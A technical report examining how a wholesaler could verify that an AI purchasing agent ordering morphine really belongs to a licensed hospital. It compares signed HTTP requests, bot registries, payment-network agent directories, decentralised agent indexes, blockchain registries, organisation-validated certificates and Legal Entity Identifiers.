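The hospital's agent in this example signs more than it has to. Meunier and Major require the signature to cover only one part of the order, the wholesaler's host name. A signature that covers no other part of the order is valid for any request to that host until it expires, and they recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Until then, a thief who found the signature in a server log could attach it to an order for two thousand ampoules.

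Signing the contents is optional because most bots only fetch pages, and a compulsory hash would make every agent hash all its data before sending any. That is reasonable for a search engine, but the wholesaler should refuse any order whose contents the signature doesn't cover. The protocol lets it request a fuller signature in its refusal.

Even the fuller signature doesn't stop someone from sending the same order twice within the minute. The usual defence is a nonce, a random value that the receiver accepts only once. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, its instructions for bot operators, recommends including one but says that Cloudflare doesn't check it. Cloudflare relies on short expiry times and suggests that a minute is often enough. Repeating a page view does little harm, but a repeated order could lead the wholesaler to ship four hundred ampoules, so it should check nonces itself or reject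 repeated order numbers.

Two of Cloudflare's own engineers, Patton and Jonathan Hoyland, told the IETF's HTTP group they were concerned that the method might not be secure enough for this use (Patton, 2025). They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would be useless on another connection. This would make signatures harder to use through a proxy. In the present design, the signature travels inside the request, so it survives when a proxy passes the request along.

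Unlike mutual TLS, this method leaves the wholesaler with a signed order that it can show an inspector. The wholesaler should save a copy of the key directory with the order, since the hospital may change its keys later.

For now, the hospital's programmers would have to check which form of `Signature-Agent` to use. Meunier and Major's September draft requires the labelled form shown above, with `sig1=` before the address. According to its instructions, last updated on 27 August 2026, Cloudflare accepts only an older form with the bare address. An agent that followed the September draft exactly would therefore have failed Cloudflare's check as described there.

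### Recognizing a caller and approving one

Meunier and Major name "continuity of bot trust" as their first objective, meaning that a website can tell it is dealing with the same party as before. The web address identifies the hospital, so the hospital can change keys without losing its history. It publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one. When a second order arrives under the same address, the wholesaler can connect it to the first order and see whether the hospital paid for the first one.

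A first order has no history to connect to. As with ANS, a fraudster at `st-annes-pharmacy.example` can pass every check described so far. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. They also let operators abandon an address and start again under a new one.

Cloudflare provides a page for testing signatures. The page returns the code 401 ("unauthorized") if a request is in the right format but Cloudflare doesn't recognize the key. It returns 200 ("OK") if Cloudflare recognizes the key and the signature is valid. The same software can sign both requests. The results differ because someone submitted the second key to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare accepted it.

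So the wholesaler needs a statement something like "we checked the licence of the hospital that uses this address", from a list keeper who did check.

### What the Signature Agent Card adds

A website can't learn much about an agent from a bare web address. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Amazon, propose a standard agent card for bots that sign their requests in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. The latest version is dated 27 October. Unlike the protocol, the card is an individual proposal that the working group hasn't adopted.

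The hospital's card could contain the agent's name, a logo, a contact address, a link to a page about the agent and a link to its keys. A separate block tells websites what the agent does with the data it collects, how many requests it is likely to send, and whether a person triggers each one. It can also state whether the agent obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a website bots should not visit. The draft is clearly designed for crawlers, such as its sample bot that looks for cat pictures.

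Software can check only a few things about a card. The address in the card must match the address it came from. The key directory should also carry a signature from each key, to show that the publisher holds the private keys and didn't copy someone else's file.

The rest is self-declared. Guerreiro and colleagues forbid software to treat the details in the bot block as verified behaviour. The name and logo deserve no more trust, because whoever controls the web address chose them. A fraudster could put "St Anne's Hospital" on a card and link to the real hospital's logo. The draft also describes no field for a company number or a licence, so even an accurate card would leave the wholesaler's main question unanswered.

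The card is still useful once the wholesaler has accepted the hospital for other reasons. It lists a person to contact when an order looks strange and an expected request rate that the wholesaler can compare with the agent's behaviour.

### Importing several lists

Guerreiro and colleagues also define a format for the lists. They call such a list a registry, although a keeper can publish one without checking anybody on it. It is a plain text file with one entry per line, and each entry is usually the web address of a key directory or a card. A medicines regulator could publish one like this:

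```
# Hospitals licensed to hold controlled drugs
https://purchasing.st-annes.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
https://pharmacy.northfield.example/agent-card
```

When Cloudflare first proposed the format in October 2025, it suggested lists of research agents or search agents and noted that anyone could maintain and host a list. The maintainer can put the file on a public server or require readers to log in. A login requirement might suit hospitals that want to keep their purchasing agents out of public view.

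A website can use several lists at once. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, Cloudflare released demonstration code for the Caddy web server that imports keys from multiple lists and checks signatures against all the agents on them. The wholesaler could combine the regulator's list with a list of its own customers and perhaps one from a hospital association.

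The weakness of this simple format is that an entry contains an address but not the reason for listing it. The line about controlled drugs in the example is a comment, which people can read but software skips, so the wholesaler's software can't determine from the entry what the keeper checked or when. If the software merges the three lists and accepts any agent it finds, an agent only has to meet the loosest keeper's standards to order morphine.

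The wholesaler would do better to keep the lists separate and set its own rule for each. It might let agents on the hospital association's list order bandages, but let only those on the regulator's list order controlled drugs.

Lists also change, so the wholesaler's software can check the keeper's server at intervals for a new version and download the file only if there is one. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues sketch a faster method, in which the keeper sends each subscriber a signed notice when it adds or removes an entry. The notice is only a prompt, so the subscriber's software fetches the list again to confirm a removal.

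### Cloudflare's verified bots

Cloudflare keeps its own list and applies it to traffic for the websites that use its network. The list began with bots such as search engine crawlers, which Cloudflare calls Verified bots. In 2025 it added a category that Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls signed agents, for software that acts for individual users. The first members included ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents.

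On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into Verified bots. It now labels each entry Direct if a single operator controls the bot, or Intermediary if many users can operate it. The same day, it launched BotBase, a searchable directory of every bot it tracks, according to Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026).

Any Cloudflare customer can submit a bot through a form in the company's dashboard. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires the bot to identify itself reliably, through Web Bot Auth, a published list of network addresses or a DNS check of its address. The bot must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

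Until August, Cloudflare's staff reviewed every bot submission by hand. Yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, and the company has automated most of the review, as Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators*. The software checks whether the bot is a duplicate, whether its User-Agent pattern overlaps with another bot's, and whether the claimed method of identification works. For a bot that uses Web Bot Auth, this last check means validating the signature. If something looks wrong, the submission goes to a person. Otherwise, Cloudflare can start tracking the bot right away. An operator whose submission fails gets a reason and can try again.

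The form asks who operates the bot, but none of the automated checks that Laxman describes would confirm the answer against a company register. This is reasonable for Cloudflare, which wants to know whether a bot identifies itself accurately and behaves well towards websites, and can observe much of that in its own traffic. Cloudflare doesn't try to find out whether St Anne's has a licence for morphine, which its traffic wouldn't show.

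Being listed also no longer guarantees a bot access. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that sites used to let all verified bots through automatically, but now a bot's category determines whether it gets in. The eleven categories describe behaviour, from building search indexes to testing security, and one bot can have several. The hospital's agent would probably fall under "Transact", which covers checkouts and other transactions on a user's behalf.

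The website's owner makes the final decision about which agents to allow. Cloudflare's *BotBase*, the directory's documentation, describes the directory as a way to see bots, with separate security rules to block them. A wholesaler that paid for Cloudflare's enterprise bot management could look up Cloudflare's identifier for the hospital's agent and use it in a rule. Anyone else can see every tracked bot and some of its details in a public copy of the directory.

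Cloudflare removes a bot from its global list of allowed bots if the operator breaches the conditions. Its examples of breaches include traffic that doesn't match the declared purpose, unpatched vulnerabilities and an attacker taking over the bot's network addresses. For repeated violations, it may withdraw Verified status from every bot the same organization runs. This gives a large operator a reason to make sure all its bots comply, but also gives Cloudflare considerable power over the operator.

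Laxman mentions "hundreds of bots" in BotBase. That is plenty for a list of search engines and AI companies, but a list of one country's hospitals could need more entries.

### When one platform signs for many hospitals

The Intermediary label points to a problem the wholesaler would probably meet early. Many hospitals will rent a purchasing agent from a company that serves hundreds of hospitals and may sign all their requests with the same key. The wholesaler could then verify that an order came from that company, but couldn't tell from the signature whether the customer was St Anne's or a fraudster who had opened an account that morning.

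Cloudflare calls this transitive trust, because the website has to trust both the platform and the platform's choice of customers. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header called `Forwarded`, in which an intermediary names the party it is acting for. In Cloudflare's example the value is `for="openai"`. If the purchasing platform sent `for="st-annes"`, the wholesaler would learn which hospital the platform believed it was serving. The wholesaler would still be relying on the platform to name the right hospital, and on whatever checks the platform ran on new customers.

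Meunier and Major allow a stronger arrangement, in which a request has more than one signature. The hospital's own software signs the order, and the platform then signs the request it forwards, including the hospital's signature. The wholesaler checks each signature against the signer's key directory. This gives the wholesaler evidence from the hospital itself, although the two signatures still don't prove that the hospital authorized the platform to act for it. The hospital would also have to manage a key, which it may have hoped to avoid by renting.

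### The payment networks' directories

Card companies already decide who can take part in their networks, and they have started to do the same for agents. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, on 14 October 2025. The protocol uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents it to merchants as a way to tell "Visa-approved" agents from malicious bots and crawlers.

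Joining Visa's list takes more work than filling in Cloudflare's form. According to Visa's developer documentation, the applicants are mainly companies that provide agents, digital wallets or shopping platforms. They must become approved participants in Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's program for purchases by agents. They must also join several other Visa services, complete the related certification programs and meet security and compliance requirements. Finally, they register with the Visa Agent Registry Service, which lets Visa validate their agents' signatures.

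A merchant, or the company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature on a request against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The sample code in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* runs the agent registry, the merchant's system and the traffic handler as separate programs. An agent that passes the check can also send details that identify the customer, which the merchant can use to fill in the checkout form. Visa can presumably drop an agent by removing its key from the registry, so that merchants who check there no longer recognize it.

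Visa's *From bot to buyer* mentions the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa cards. This figure indicates how far the protocol could spread, but it doesn't measure how many merchants check signatures or how many agents Visa has approved.

Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, registers and verifies agents before they can make payments. Mastercard has also worked with Cloudflare so that merchants can recognize those agents through Web Bot Auth signatures.

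The wholesaler would learn more from either company's approval than from a listing in BotBase, because a payment network has money at stake and can make applicants sign contracts. But the approval covers the company that provides the agent and its fitness to handle payments. If St Anne's ordered through an approved shopping platform, the wholesaler could be fairly confident about the platform. But the wholesaler would learn nothing about the hospital's morphine licence, and a fraudster with a stolen card might be using the same platform. Many hospitals also pay for medicines later by invoice, so the card network may not be involved.

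### Catalogs of a company's own agents

Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google also offer products they call agent registries, but these are mainly inventories. A company that runs dozens of agents uses one to record what each agent does, who is responsible for it and which tools and data it can access. Staff can then find an existing agent instead of building another, and the security team can spot agents that nobody approved.

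If St Anne's had such a catalog, its entry for the purchasing agent might contain almost everything the wholesaler wanted to know, including the name of the pharmacist in charge. But the catalog would be for the hospital's own staff and software, and a supplier would not ordinarily have an account to search it. The hospital would have to open part of it to outsiders or publish the relevant facts elsewhere. Even then, the wholesaler would be reading the hospital's description of itself, which the cloud company hosting it might not have checked.

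A catalog can still help the wholesaler indirectly, by helping the hospital keep its public key directory accurate. When the hospital retires a purchasing agent, someone has to remove its key from the website. A hospital that doesn't know which agents it has will probably leave old keys there, and the wholesaler's software would keep accepting them.

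## Can a directory work without a central operator?

ANS depends on a registration authority, and Cloudflare and Visa each decide which agents go on their lists. If one of these organizations refused St Anne's, or its servers failed, the wholesaler might have no way to check the hospital's agent. Several projects, including NANDA, AGNTCY's directory, ERC-8004 and ARD, try to avoid this by spreading a directory across many computers with different owners. They spread out the storage and the searching, but none of them can establish by itself that St Anne's is a hospital with a morphine licence, so the wholesaler still has to trust whoever vouches for that.

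### NANDA: a small index that points elsewhere

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the NANDA project that began at MIT, proposes an index that holds only an identifier, a few web addresses and a signature for each agent. A separate document called AgentFacts lists the agent's abilities, certificates and current network addresses. The agent's operator can keep this document on its own website or with another host. An agent may change its network address every few minutes, and an index of billions of agents would be hard to keep current if it stored those addresses. The index instead stores the web address of the AgentFacts, which rarely has to change.

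Suppose the morphine order gives the agent's name as `urn:agent:st-annes:purchasing`. The wholesaler's software would look it up like this:

1. It asks the index for that name. The reply, called an AgentAddr, contains the agent's identifier, the web address of its AgentFacts and the length of time the wholesaler may keep the reply (an hour in the sample record).
2. It checks the index's signature on the reply, using a public key for the index that the wholesaler must already have.
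3. It fetches the AgentFacts from the hospital's website or from a copy on somebody else's server. If it uses the copy, the hospital can't see who is looking.
4. It checks the signatures on the verifiable credentials in the AgentFacts. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that anyone with the issuer's public key can check. One from the medicines regulator might confirm that St Anne's may hold morphine.
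5. It decides whether to accept each issuer, and makes sure that the credential is still valid.

Raskar and colleagues wrote this procedure for a client that wants to call an agent, so it ends when the client connects. The wholesaler also has to check that the order was signed with the agent's own key. Otherwise, a fraudster could put the hospital's name on an order and let the wholesaler read the hospital's genuine credentials. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFacts as the place for an agent's keys, but the full sample in *Beyond DNS* has no field for one. The closest field is an optional decentralized identifier (DID) for the provider, a name that software can use to look up keys.

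The wholesaler has to trust that the index gave the name `st-annes` to the right organization. Wang and colleagues describe an index in which users log in with a Google account and edit the entries they own. A Google login shows that somebody controls an account, not that they work for a hospital. According to *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a rival identity system, NANDA does not fully define how a record is tied to its owner or who has authority over it.

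Running the index in several places protects against outages but not against wrong entries. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose authors include the leaders of NANDA and AGNTCY, reports a plan to host the index at 15 universities. If MIT's server failed, the wholesaler could ask another university. But if all of them held the same wrong entry for `st-annes`, the wholesaler would get the same wrong answer from each.

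The wholesaler also has to trust the issuers. In the sample AgentFacts, Salesforce is both the provider of a translation agent and the issuer of the certificate that marks it "verified". If St Anne's issued its own agent's certificate, the wholesaler would have only the hospital's signed claim about itself.

Raskar and colleagues are inconsistent about who signs the AgentFacts. In one passage the agent signs its own document, while in another an authorized issuer must sign every document. If the hospital signs, only the hospital vouches for its claim to have a licence. If the regulator signs the whole document, it has to sign again every time the agent's network address changes, and the design allows for addresses that last five minutes. The hospital should probably sign the details that change, and the regulator should sign a separate credential about the licence. That credential would have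 to include the hospital's identifier or key, or a fraudster could copy it into another agent's AgentFacts.

*Beyond DNS* proposes a design and reports no tests. Its figures, such as lookups in under a second worldwide and 10,000 updates a second for each section of the index, are targets. At least one target, fitting each index record in 120 bytes, looks doubtful because the three web addresses in the sample record total 158 characters and the signature would add 64 bytes.

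### AGNTCY: a name computed from the record

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory that names each record by a hash of its contents, a method called content addressing. The wholesaler can fetch a record from any server, even one it distrusts, compute the hash and check that it matches the name. This check works because nobody knows a practical way to write a different record with the same hash.

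So the hash proves that the record is unchanged, but not that it is true. A fraudster can write a record that describes "St Anne's Hospital, licensed to hold morphine" and includes the fraudster's own key. Every copy of that record will also pass the hash check.

A hash also doesn't show that a record is current. When the hospital updates its record, the new version gets a new hash and therefore a new name, but the old version still matches the old name. A wholesaler with only the old name can't tell from it that the hospital has replaced the record.

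#### Finding a record across many servers

The servers, or nodes, find records through a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup table that they divide among themselves. AGNTCY uses the well-known Kademlia design. Every node and every entry has a long number, and the nodes nearest to an entry store it. The distance between two numbers is their XOR, which in binary has a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. With four-digit numbers, an entry at 1011 is at distance 0001, or 1, from a node at 1010, and at distance 1000, or 8, from a node at 0011.

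A node that doesn't have the entry directs the search to closer nodes whose addresses it has. Each step typically cuts the remaining distance by at least half, so a search takes around 10 steps among a thousand nodes and around 20 among a million. No node needs to store the whole table. A new node needs the address of at least one existing node to join, and if that existing node is hostile, it can misdirect the new one.

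A search for agents has two stages. The first turns a skill, such as summarizing text, into a list of record hashes, and the second finds the servers that hold those records. So an operator can move a record to another server without anyone rebuilding the list of skills. The wholesaler could skip the first stage if the hospital's agent included its record's hash with the order.

A client should not use the search filters as a security check. It can limit a search to an area such as healthcare, but in Muscariello and colleagues' design, it ignores the limit if the list for that area is missing. That is reasonable for browsing, but if a wholesaler relied on the filter to admit only healthcare agents, a missing list would let in agents from every other trade.

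#### Signatures and readable names

Records can also carry an optional signature. AGNTCY uses Sigstore, a service for signing software. The hospital's employee logs in, for example through the hospital's normal login system, and receives a short-lived certificate. The employee then signs the record, and the signature is entered in a public log. The wholesaler can tell which account signed the record if it trusts the login system, Sigstore's certificate authority and the log.

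Muscariello and colleagues argue that clients can detect a forged record even if it has no signature, because its hash won't match the one in older lists they have stored. That helps a wholesaler that has dealt with the hospital before, but St Anne's is a new customer, so the wholesaler has no older hash to compare.

The directory relies on the DNS for readable names. AGNTCY lets an operator link a name such as `st-annes.example/purchasing` to a record's hash, and the link can be checked through the domain. In sample code that AGNTCY (2026) published in June, a record with an invalid signature fails, but a record that fails the name check only produces a warning. If the wholesaler's developers copied that code, their system could accept a record under the hospital's name with the fraudster's valid signature.

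Singh and colleagues nonetheless write that the directory achieves all three properties in Zooko's triangle. The triangle is an old conjecture that a naming system can have at most two of three properties: names that people can read, names that nobody can forge, and no central authority. AGNTCY's hashes have the last two. The readable names come from descriptions attached to the records, and hashes and signatures don't stop two records from both using the name St Anne's. If the hospital proves its name through the DNS instead, the wholesaler again relies on the DNS hierarchy.

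Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore is a partly central root of trust. They suggest operators could also record a hash of each signature on a blockchain, using ERC-8004.

### ERC-8004: three registries on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep matching copies of, so no single computer can rewrite it. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for Ethereum, one of the largest public blockchains. It defines three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain and whose code determines who may write to it.

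| Registry | What it stores | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, its owner's account, and a link to a file that describes the agent | Anyone can create an entry by paying the network's fee. After that, only the owner or someone the owner approves can change it. |
| Reputation | Scores for an agent, with optional labels and a link to a longer comment | Any account except those of the agent's owner and approved operators. Raters can withdraw their own scores. |
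| Validation | Requests to check an agent's work, and results from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner or an approved operator makes the request. Only the validator named in it can record a result. |

If St Anne's created a token, no company could delete it, and the hospital could change its cloud provider or AI model without losing it. The wholesaler could verify that the token's owner controls a particular Ethereum account. But the owner writes the descriptive file that supplies the name "St Anne's Hospital". The owner can also sell the token, and the agent's ratings transfer with it. The chain records the sale, but the wholesaler would notice only if it checked.

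Under the standard, an operator can choose to connect an agent to a domain by publishing the token's details on its own website. The wholesaler would then be trusting the domain, as it does with Web Bot Auth.

The validation registry comes closest to what the wholesaler needs. The medicines regulator could act as a validator and record that the hospital has a licence. The program would guarantee that the result came from the account named in the request. But because anyone can open an account and call it a medicines regulator, the wholesaler would have to find out which account belonged to the real one, perhaps from the regulator's website.

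Ratings are less useful here. Other suppliers might report that St Anne's pays on time, but that doesn't help verify its licence, and some of the raters may be the agent's owner using other accounts. Everything on the chain is also public, so a supplier that rated the hospital would reveal that the hospital is its customer.

The wholesaler could read the chain through its own Ethereum node and verify the data itself. Many companies use a commercial provider instead, so they must also trust that provider to report the registry's contents accurately.

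Muscariello and colleagues keep AGNTCY's records off the blockchain to save money and time, and protect them with hashes and signatures. This design is closer to ERC-8004 than it seems, because an ERC-8004 entry mostly links to a file stored elsewhere. Both designs need someone to host the descriptive record and someone to vouch for it.

### ARD: many search services and one domain name

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), the specification that works like a search engine for agents and tools, lets each operator control its own records. St Anne's hospital would publish a catalog file on its website, at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`, without needing anyone's permission. Search services, which ARD calls registries, would collect catalogs from many websites and index them.

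A client sends one service a description of what it needs and gets back a ranked list. The service can also query other services and merge their answers, or refer the client to them. This arrangement, called federation, means that no service needs a complete index. InfoQ (2026) quotes Jennifer Marsman, a principal engineer at Microsoft, as saying that the aim is not a single global catalog and that ARD doesn't replace decisions about whom to trust.

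Each entry's name contains its publisher's domain. According to ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a search service must check that a catalog comes from the domain in its names, or has a cryptographic link to that domain. If the service followed this rule, a fraudster's website could not list an agent under `st-annes.example`, but the fraudster could still register `st-annes-pharmacy.example` and list one under that name.

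ARD's developers state in their FAQ that the protocol itself "verifies nothing and vouches for no one". They say trust comes from the people who curate each search service and from the checks that clients make. They also warn clients not to treat a high search ranking as a sign of safety.

*ARD Finds the Agent, AID Proves It* (Agent Community, 2026) argues that this leaves a serious gap. Agent Community promotes a competing way to prove identity through the DNS. In the June post, one of its members points out that a client receives the search service's copy of an entry, so a careless service anywhere in the federation lowers the standard for everyone who uses its results. The signatures that could reveal a changed entry are optional.

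The same post claims that ARD's forms of identity don't work between strangers, because they assume both sides have already joined a shared system. That seems right for SPIFFE, which companies mostly use to identify their own software, but too strong for `did:web`, which ARD also accepts. A `did:web` identifier leads to a key on an ordinary website, and the wholesaler could fetch it without prior arrangement.

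The post's argument about where to keep that key is stronger. If the catalog and the key are on the same web server, an attacker who breaks in can replace both, and the signature will still verify. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, an independent guide, calls such a check circular. Keeping the key in the DNS helps if different people control the DNS and the web server, but a small hospital may not manage that separation.

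For this order, the wholesaler could skip the search services, because the hospital's agent has already given its domain and the wholesaler can fetch the catalog from there. An entry can link to documents such as security audits and, in principle, a medicines licence. The wholesaler would then need to know who issued the licence and whether it was genuine, as with NANDA.

### What tests and user numbers show

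The AGNTCY paper, like *Beyond DNS*, has no speed tests. Muscariello and colleagues give formulas for the sources of delay and for when copying a record to another server is worthwhile, but no measurements to use in them. AGNTCY expects its directory to handle thousands of nodes and millions of records, but has not published a test of this. It describes version 1.0 as ready for production, but its public server is read-only and intended for experiments.

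Two related projects have run tests, although both designs keep a central root. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports a prototype that took an average of 58 milliseconds to register an agent and 25 to answer a query. The slowest one percent of queries took 165 milliseconds or more. The prototype handled over 19,000 registrations and 29,000 queries a second without slowing noticeably.

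*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) describes a smaller but more realistic test, with two laptops and a cloud server. The team registered batches of between 30 and 2,000 agents, five times each, and timed how long both search nodes took to see them all. The median was about 18 seconds for 30 agents and 488 seconds for 2,000, or roughly four agents a second for the largest batch. The difference from 19,000 a second comes partly from the equipment and partly from what each team timed. This test included the time registrations took to reach the search nodes, which matters because a registration is of little use to a wholesaler until it reaches the server the wholesaler queries.

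Neither result shows how a directory with no root would perform if nodes were hostile or kept joining and leaving. Speed also isn't the wholesaler's main problem, since it could easily wait a few seconds to check an order for morphine.

HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) counted 18,344 agents in ERC-8004's registry on Ethereum in March, 438 on the Solana blockchain, and 2,702 in NANDA. HOL, which runs a search service for agents, took these figures from a snapshot of its own index of 15 registries. They are counts of entries, and don't measure how many agents were running or how many operators they had. HOL also interprets "agent" broadly. The five entries with its highest trust scores were all language models from Google and xAI, each with 100 out of 100. The wholesaler couldn't use such a score to identify who was placing an order.

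ARD is newer, with a first draft dated 28 May 2026, according to API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*. InfoQ lists two early implementations, GitHub's Agent Finder and Hugging Face's Discover Tool. AGNTCY added ARD support to its own directory in June. That version could list agents but did not yet support ARD's standard search request, which API Evangelist says is the only feature every ARD service must have.

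### Who decides whom to believe?

These designs are mainly meant to reduce dependence on a central operator. If a central registry goes offline, nobody can check its agents, and if its operator refuses a hospital or raises the price, the hospital may have no alternative. ARD's developers describe central directories as gatekeepers for this reason. With ARD, St Anne's keeps its record on its own domain, and any search service can index it. With AGNTCY, any server can hold a copy of the record, and the wholesaler can detect a bad copy. An operator can keep its records when it changes suppliers.

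Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey, which compares NANDA and AGNTCY with three other approaches. These are the MCP Registry, a central list whose publishers log in through GitHub; agent cards that operators host themselves; and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory for a company's own agents. They find the central systems simpler to run but warn about single points of failure and dependence on one vendor. They compared the designs without testing them, and they had too little documentation to assess Microsoft's product properly. Several of them also work on the two systems that come out best.

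The main objection is that the wholesaler now has to decide whom to believe. With a central registry, it has one organization to investigate. With NANDA it has to choose among credential issuers, with AGNTCY among signers, and with ERC-8004 among validators and raters. Data Transfer Initiative's *What–or whom–do you trust?* (2026) makes the related point that whoever carries out the technical checks has to be trustworthy.

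The designers mostly accept this and offer tools to help. Raskar and colleagues would let the wholesaler accept only issuers on its own list, or require at least two independent audits. Muscariello and colleagues describe rules that software could apply automatically, such as a minimum number of signers, a set of approved login systems and a maximum age for records. Under ARD, a company can use a search service whose curators have already done the vetting.

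These replies work better for the wholesaler than for most companies. In a country with one medicines regulator, the wholesaler's list of acceptable issuers for morphine licences needs only one name. Two independent audits would add little, because auditors cannot grant licences. An exporter with customers in forty countries would have to identify forty regulators and keep track of their keys. A shop that sells office chairs has no obvious authority to turn to.

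Many companies will probably pay someone else to make these decisions. Google already presents its Agent Registry, a product for businesses, as part of ARD's federated network. A wholesaler that used only Google's results would have a central operator again, but one that was easier to leave. St Anne's record would still be on the hospital's own domain, so the wholesaler could switch to another service without asking the hospital to register again.

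## How can an entry show who operates an agent and what it is accredited for?

Whichever search service the wholesaler uses, it finds a record on a domain. Control of `purchasing.st-annes.example` doesn't show that a hospital runs the agent, or that the hospital is licensed to buy morphine. The wholesaler also needs a statement connecting the domain or the agent's key to a legal entity, which a company register can support, and a statement of what that entity may buy, which only the medicines regulator can make.

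### Certificates that name an organization

CAs have long sold certificates that name an organization. For an organization-validated (OV) certificate, the CA checks control of the domain as usual, then looks the applicant up in a company register or similar source. It also confirms the request with the organization, using contact details it found independently. The certificate includes the organization's legal name and location beside the domain.

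Extended Validation (EV) certificates follow stricter rules, which the CA/Browser Forum first published in 2007. The CA must confirm that the entity legally exists, that it has a real place of business, and that the person who approved the request had the authority to do so. An EV certificate also includes the entity's place of incorporation and registration number, so the wholesaler could learn from it that `st-annes.example` belongs to St Anne's Hospital, company number 01234567.

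ANS, the naming service that ties agents to domains, allows OV and EV certificates but doesn't require them. In their April draft, Courtney and colleagues let either type raise an agent's identity score with the services that rate agents, but they note that agents' addresses rarely have one.

In the April draft, Bronze, Silver and Gold are only levels of technical checking. GoDaddy's marketing piece *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* instead describes them as badges that reflect how thoroughly somebody has validated the operator, including OV and EV checks on the company. A wholesaler that relied on this description could wrongly assume that somebody had looked up the operator of every "Gold" agent.

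Chrome's rules are pushing public CAs to stop issuing website certificates that can also identify the side that opens a connection. So the hospital would probably need a separate certificate to prove the same facts when its agent opens the connection.

### What went wrong with Extended Validation

Browsers used to display the company name from an EV certificate next to the web address, usually in green. A bank's customer would see the bank's name there, and a fraudster supposedly couldn't get a certificate with that name.

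In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll founded a company in Kentucky and named it Stripe, Inc. The well-known payments company with that name is a Delaware corporation, but each US state keeps its own company register, so Kentucky could register the same name. The CA Comodo checked that Carroll's company existed and issued an EV certificate. Browsers that displayed company names then showed the same name for both companies' sites. By Carroll's account, this took less than an hour of work and cost $177, with $100 for the incorporation and $77 for the certificate.

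Comodo revoked the certificate the following year, but it had followed the rules when issuing it, because a company named Stripe, Inc. did control the domain. The rules had never required legal names to be unique, and they couldn't have, since company registers don't require unique names either.

It was also unclear whether anybody looked at the green name. In 2007 Collin Jackson and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 people tried to tell real websites from fake ones. The indicator didn't help untrained participants spot the fakes. Those who had read the browser's help page about it became more likely to accept both real and fake sites. In 2019 Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google reported a far larger test in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. They hid the indicator from some Chrome users but not others, and most measures of what people did on the sites stayed the same.

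Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it behind a click in autumn 2019. Certificate authorities still sell extended validation (EV) certificates, but visitors no longer see the company name unless they look for it.

When the wholesaler's software checks the certificate, the problem of inattentive users mostly goes away, because software won't overlook a field that its developers told it to compare. But a developer has to write that comparison. Standard TLS software checks that a trusted CA signed the certificate and that the domain matches, and by default it accepts both domain-validated and EV certificates. If nobody at the wholesaler adds a rule about the organization, the system will ignore the company name in the certificate.

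The Stripe trick fails against software that compares registration numbers rather than names. Carroll's company and the payments company were registered in different states under different numbers, and EV certificates include both the state and the number. Software that looks for company number 01234567 in the right register can't confuse St Anne's Hospital with another organization of the same name.

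That only helps if the wholesaler knows the right number. For a first order, it would naturally look in the regulator's record of licensed hospitals. If that record lists hospitals only by name and street address, a person will have to match the two records by hand, and the automated check will again depend on comparing names.

Automation also doesn't stop real companies with bad intentions. A fraudster can register a company, get a properly issued EV certificate for it, and pass every check while claiming to be a hospital, because the CA never checked whether the company was one.

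### A number for each legal entity

Registration numbers are awkward to use across borders because every register has its own format, and two registers can issue the same number. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) avoids this by giving each legal entity a 20-character code that refers to it alone worldwide. Regulators created the LEI after the 2008 financial crisis, when they struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system, and independent issuers assign the codes and check each entity's details.

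The last two characters are check digits. To verify a code, software replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11, and so on), reads the result as one long number, and divides it by 97. The remainder should be 1. To calculate the check digits for a shortened code that starts with ST, software converts the letters to 2829 and adds two zeros. Dividing 282,900 by 97 leaves a remainder of 48, and subtracting 48 from 98 gives the check digits 50. The full code is ST50, which converts to 282,950 and leaves a remainder of 1. This check catches typing errors but not deliberately made-up codes, since anyone can calculate matching check digits.

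The evidence behind an LEI comes from the issuer's checks. According to *The LEI in Numbers*, by GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026), more than 3.1 million LEIs were active in the second quarter of 2026, and issuers had matched every detail against authoritative public sources for 87.9 percent of them.

Entities are supposed to confirm their details every year, but the overall renewal rate was 57.1 percent, with Japan the highest at 89.8 percent. An entity that skips renewal keeps its code, so the wholesaler should check the date of the last verification as well as the code. Coverage could be a bigger obstacle, because LEIs spread mainly through financial regulation. Kech counts only about 6,800 government entities among the holders, so many public hospitals would have to get an LEI first.

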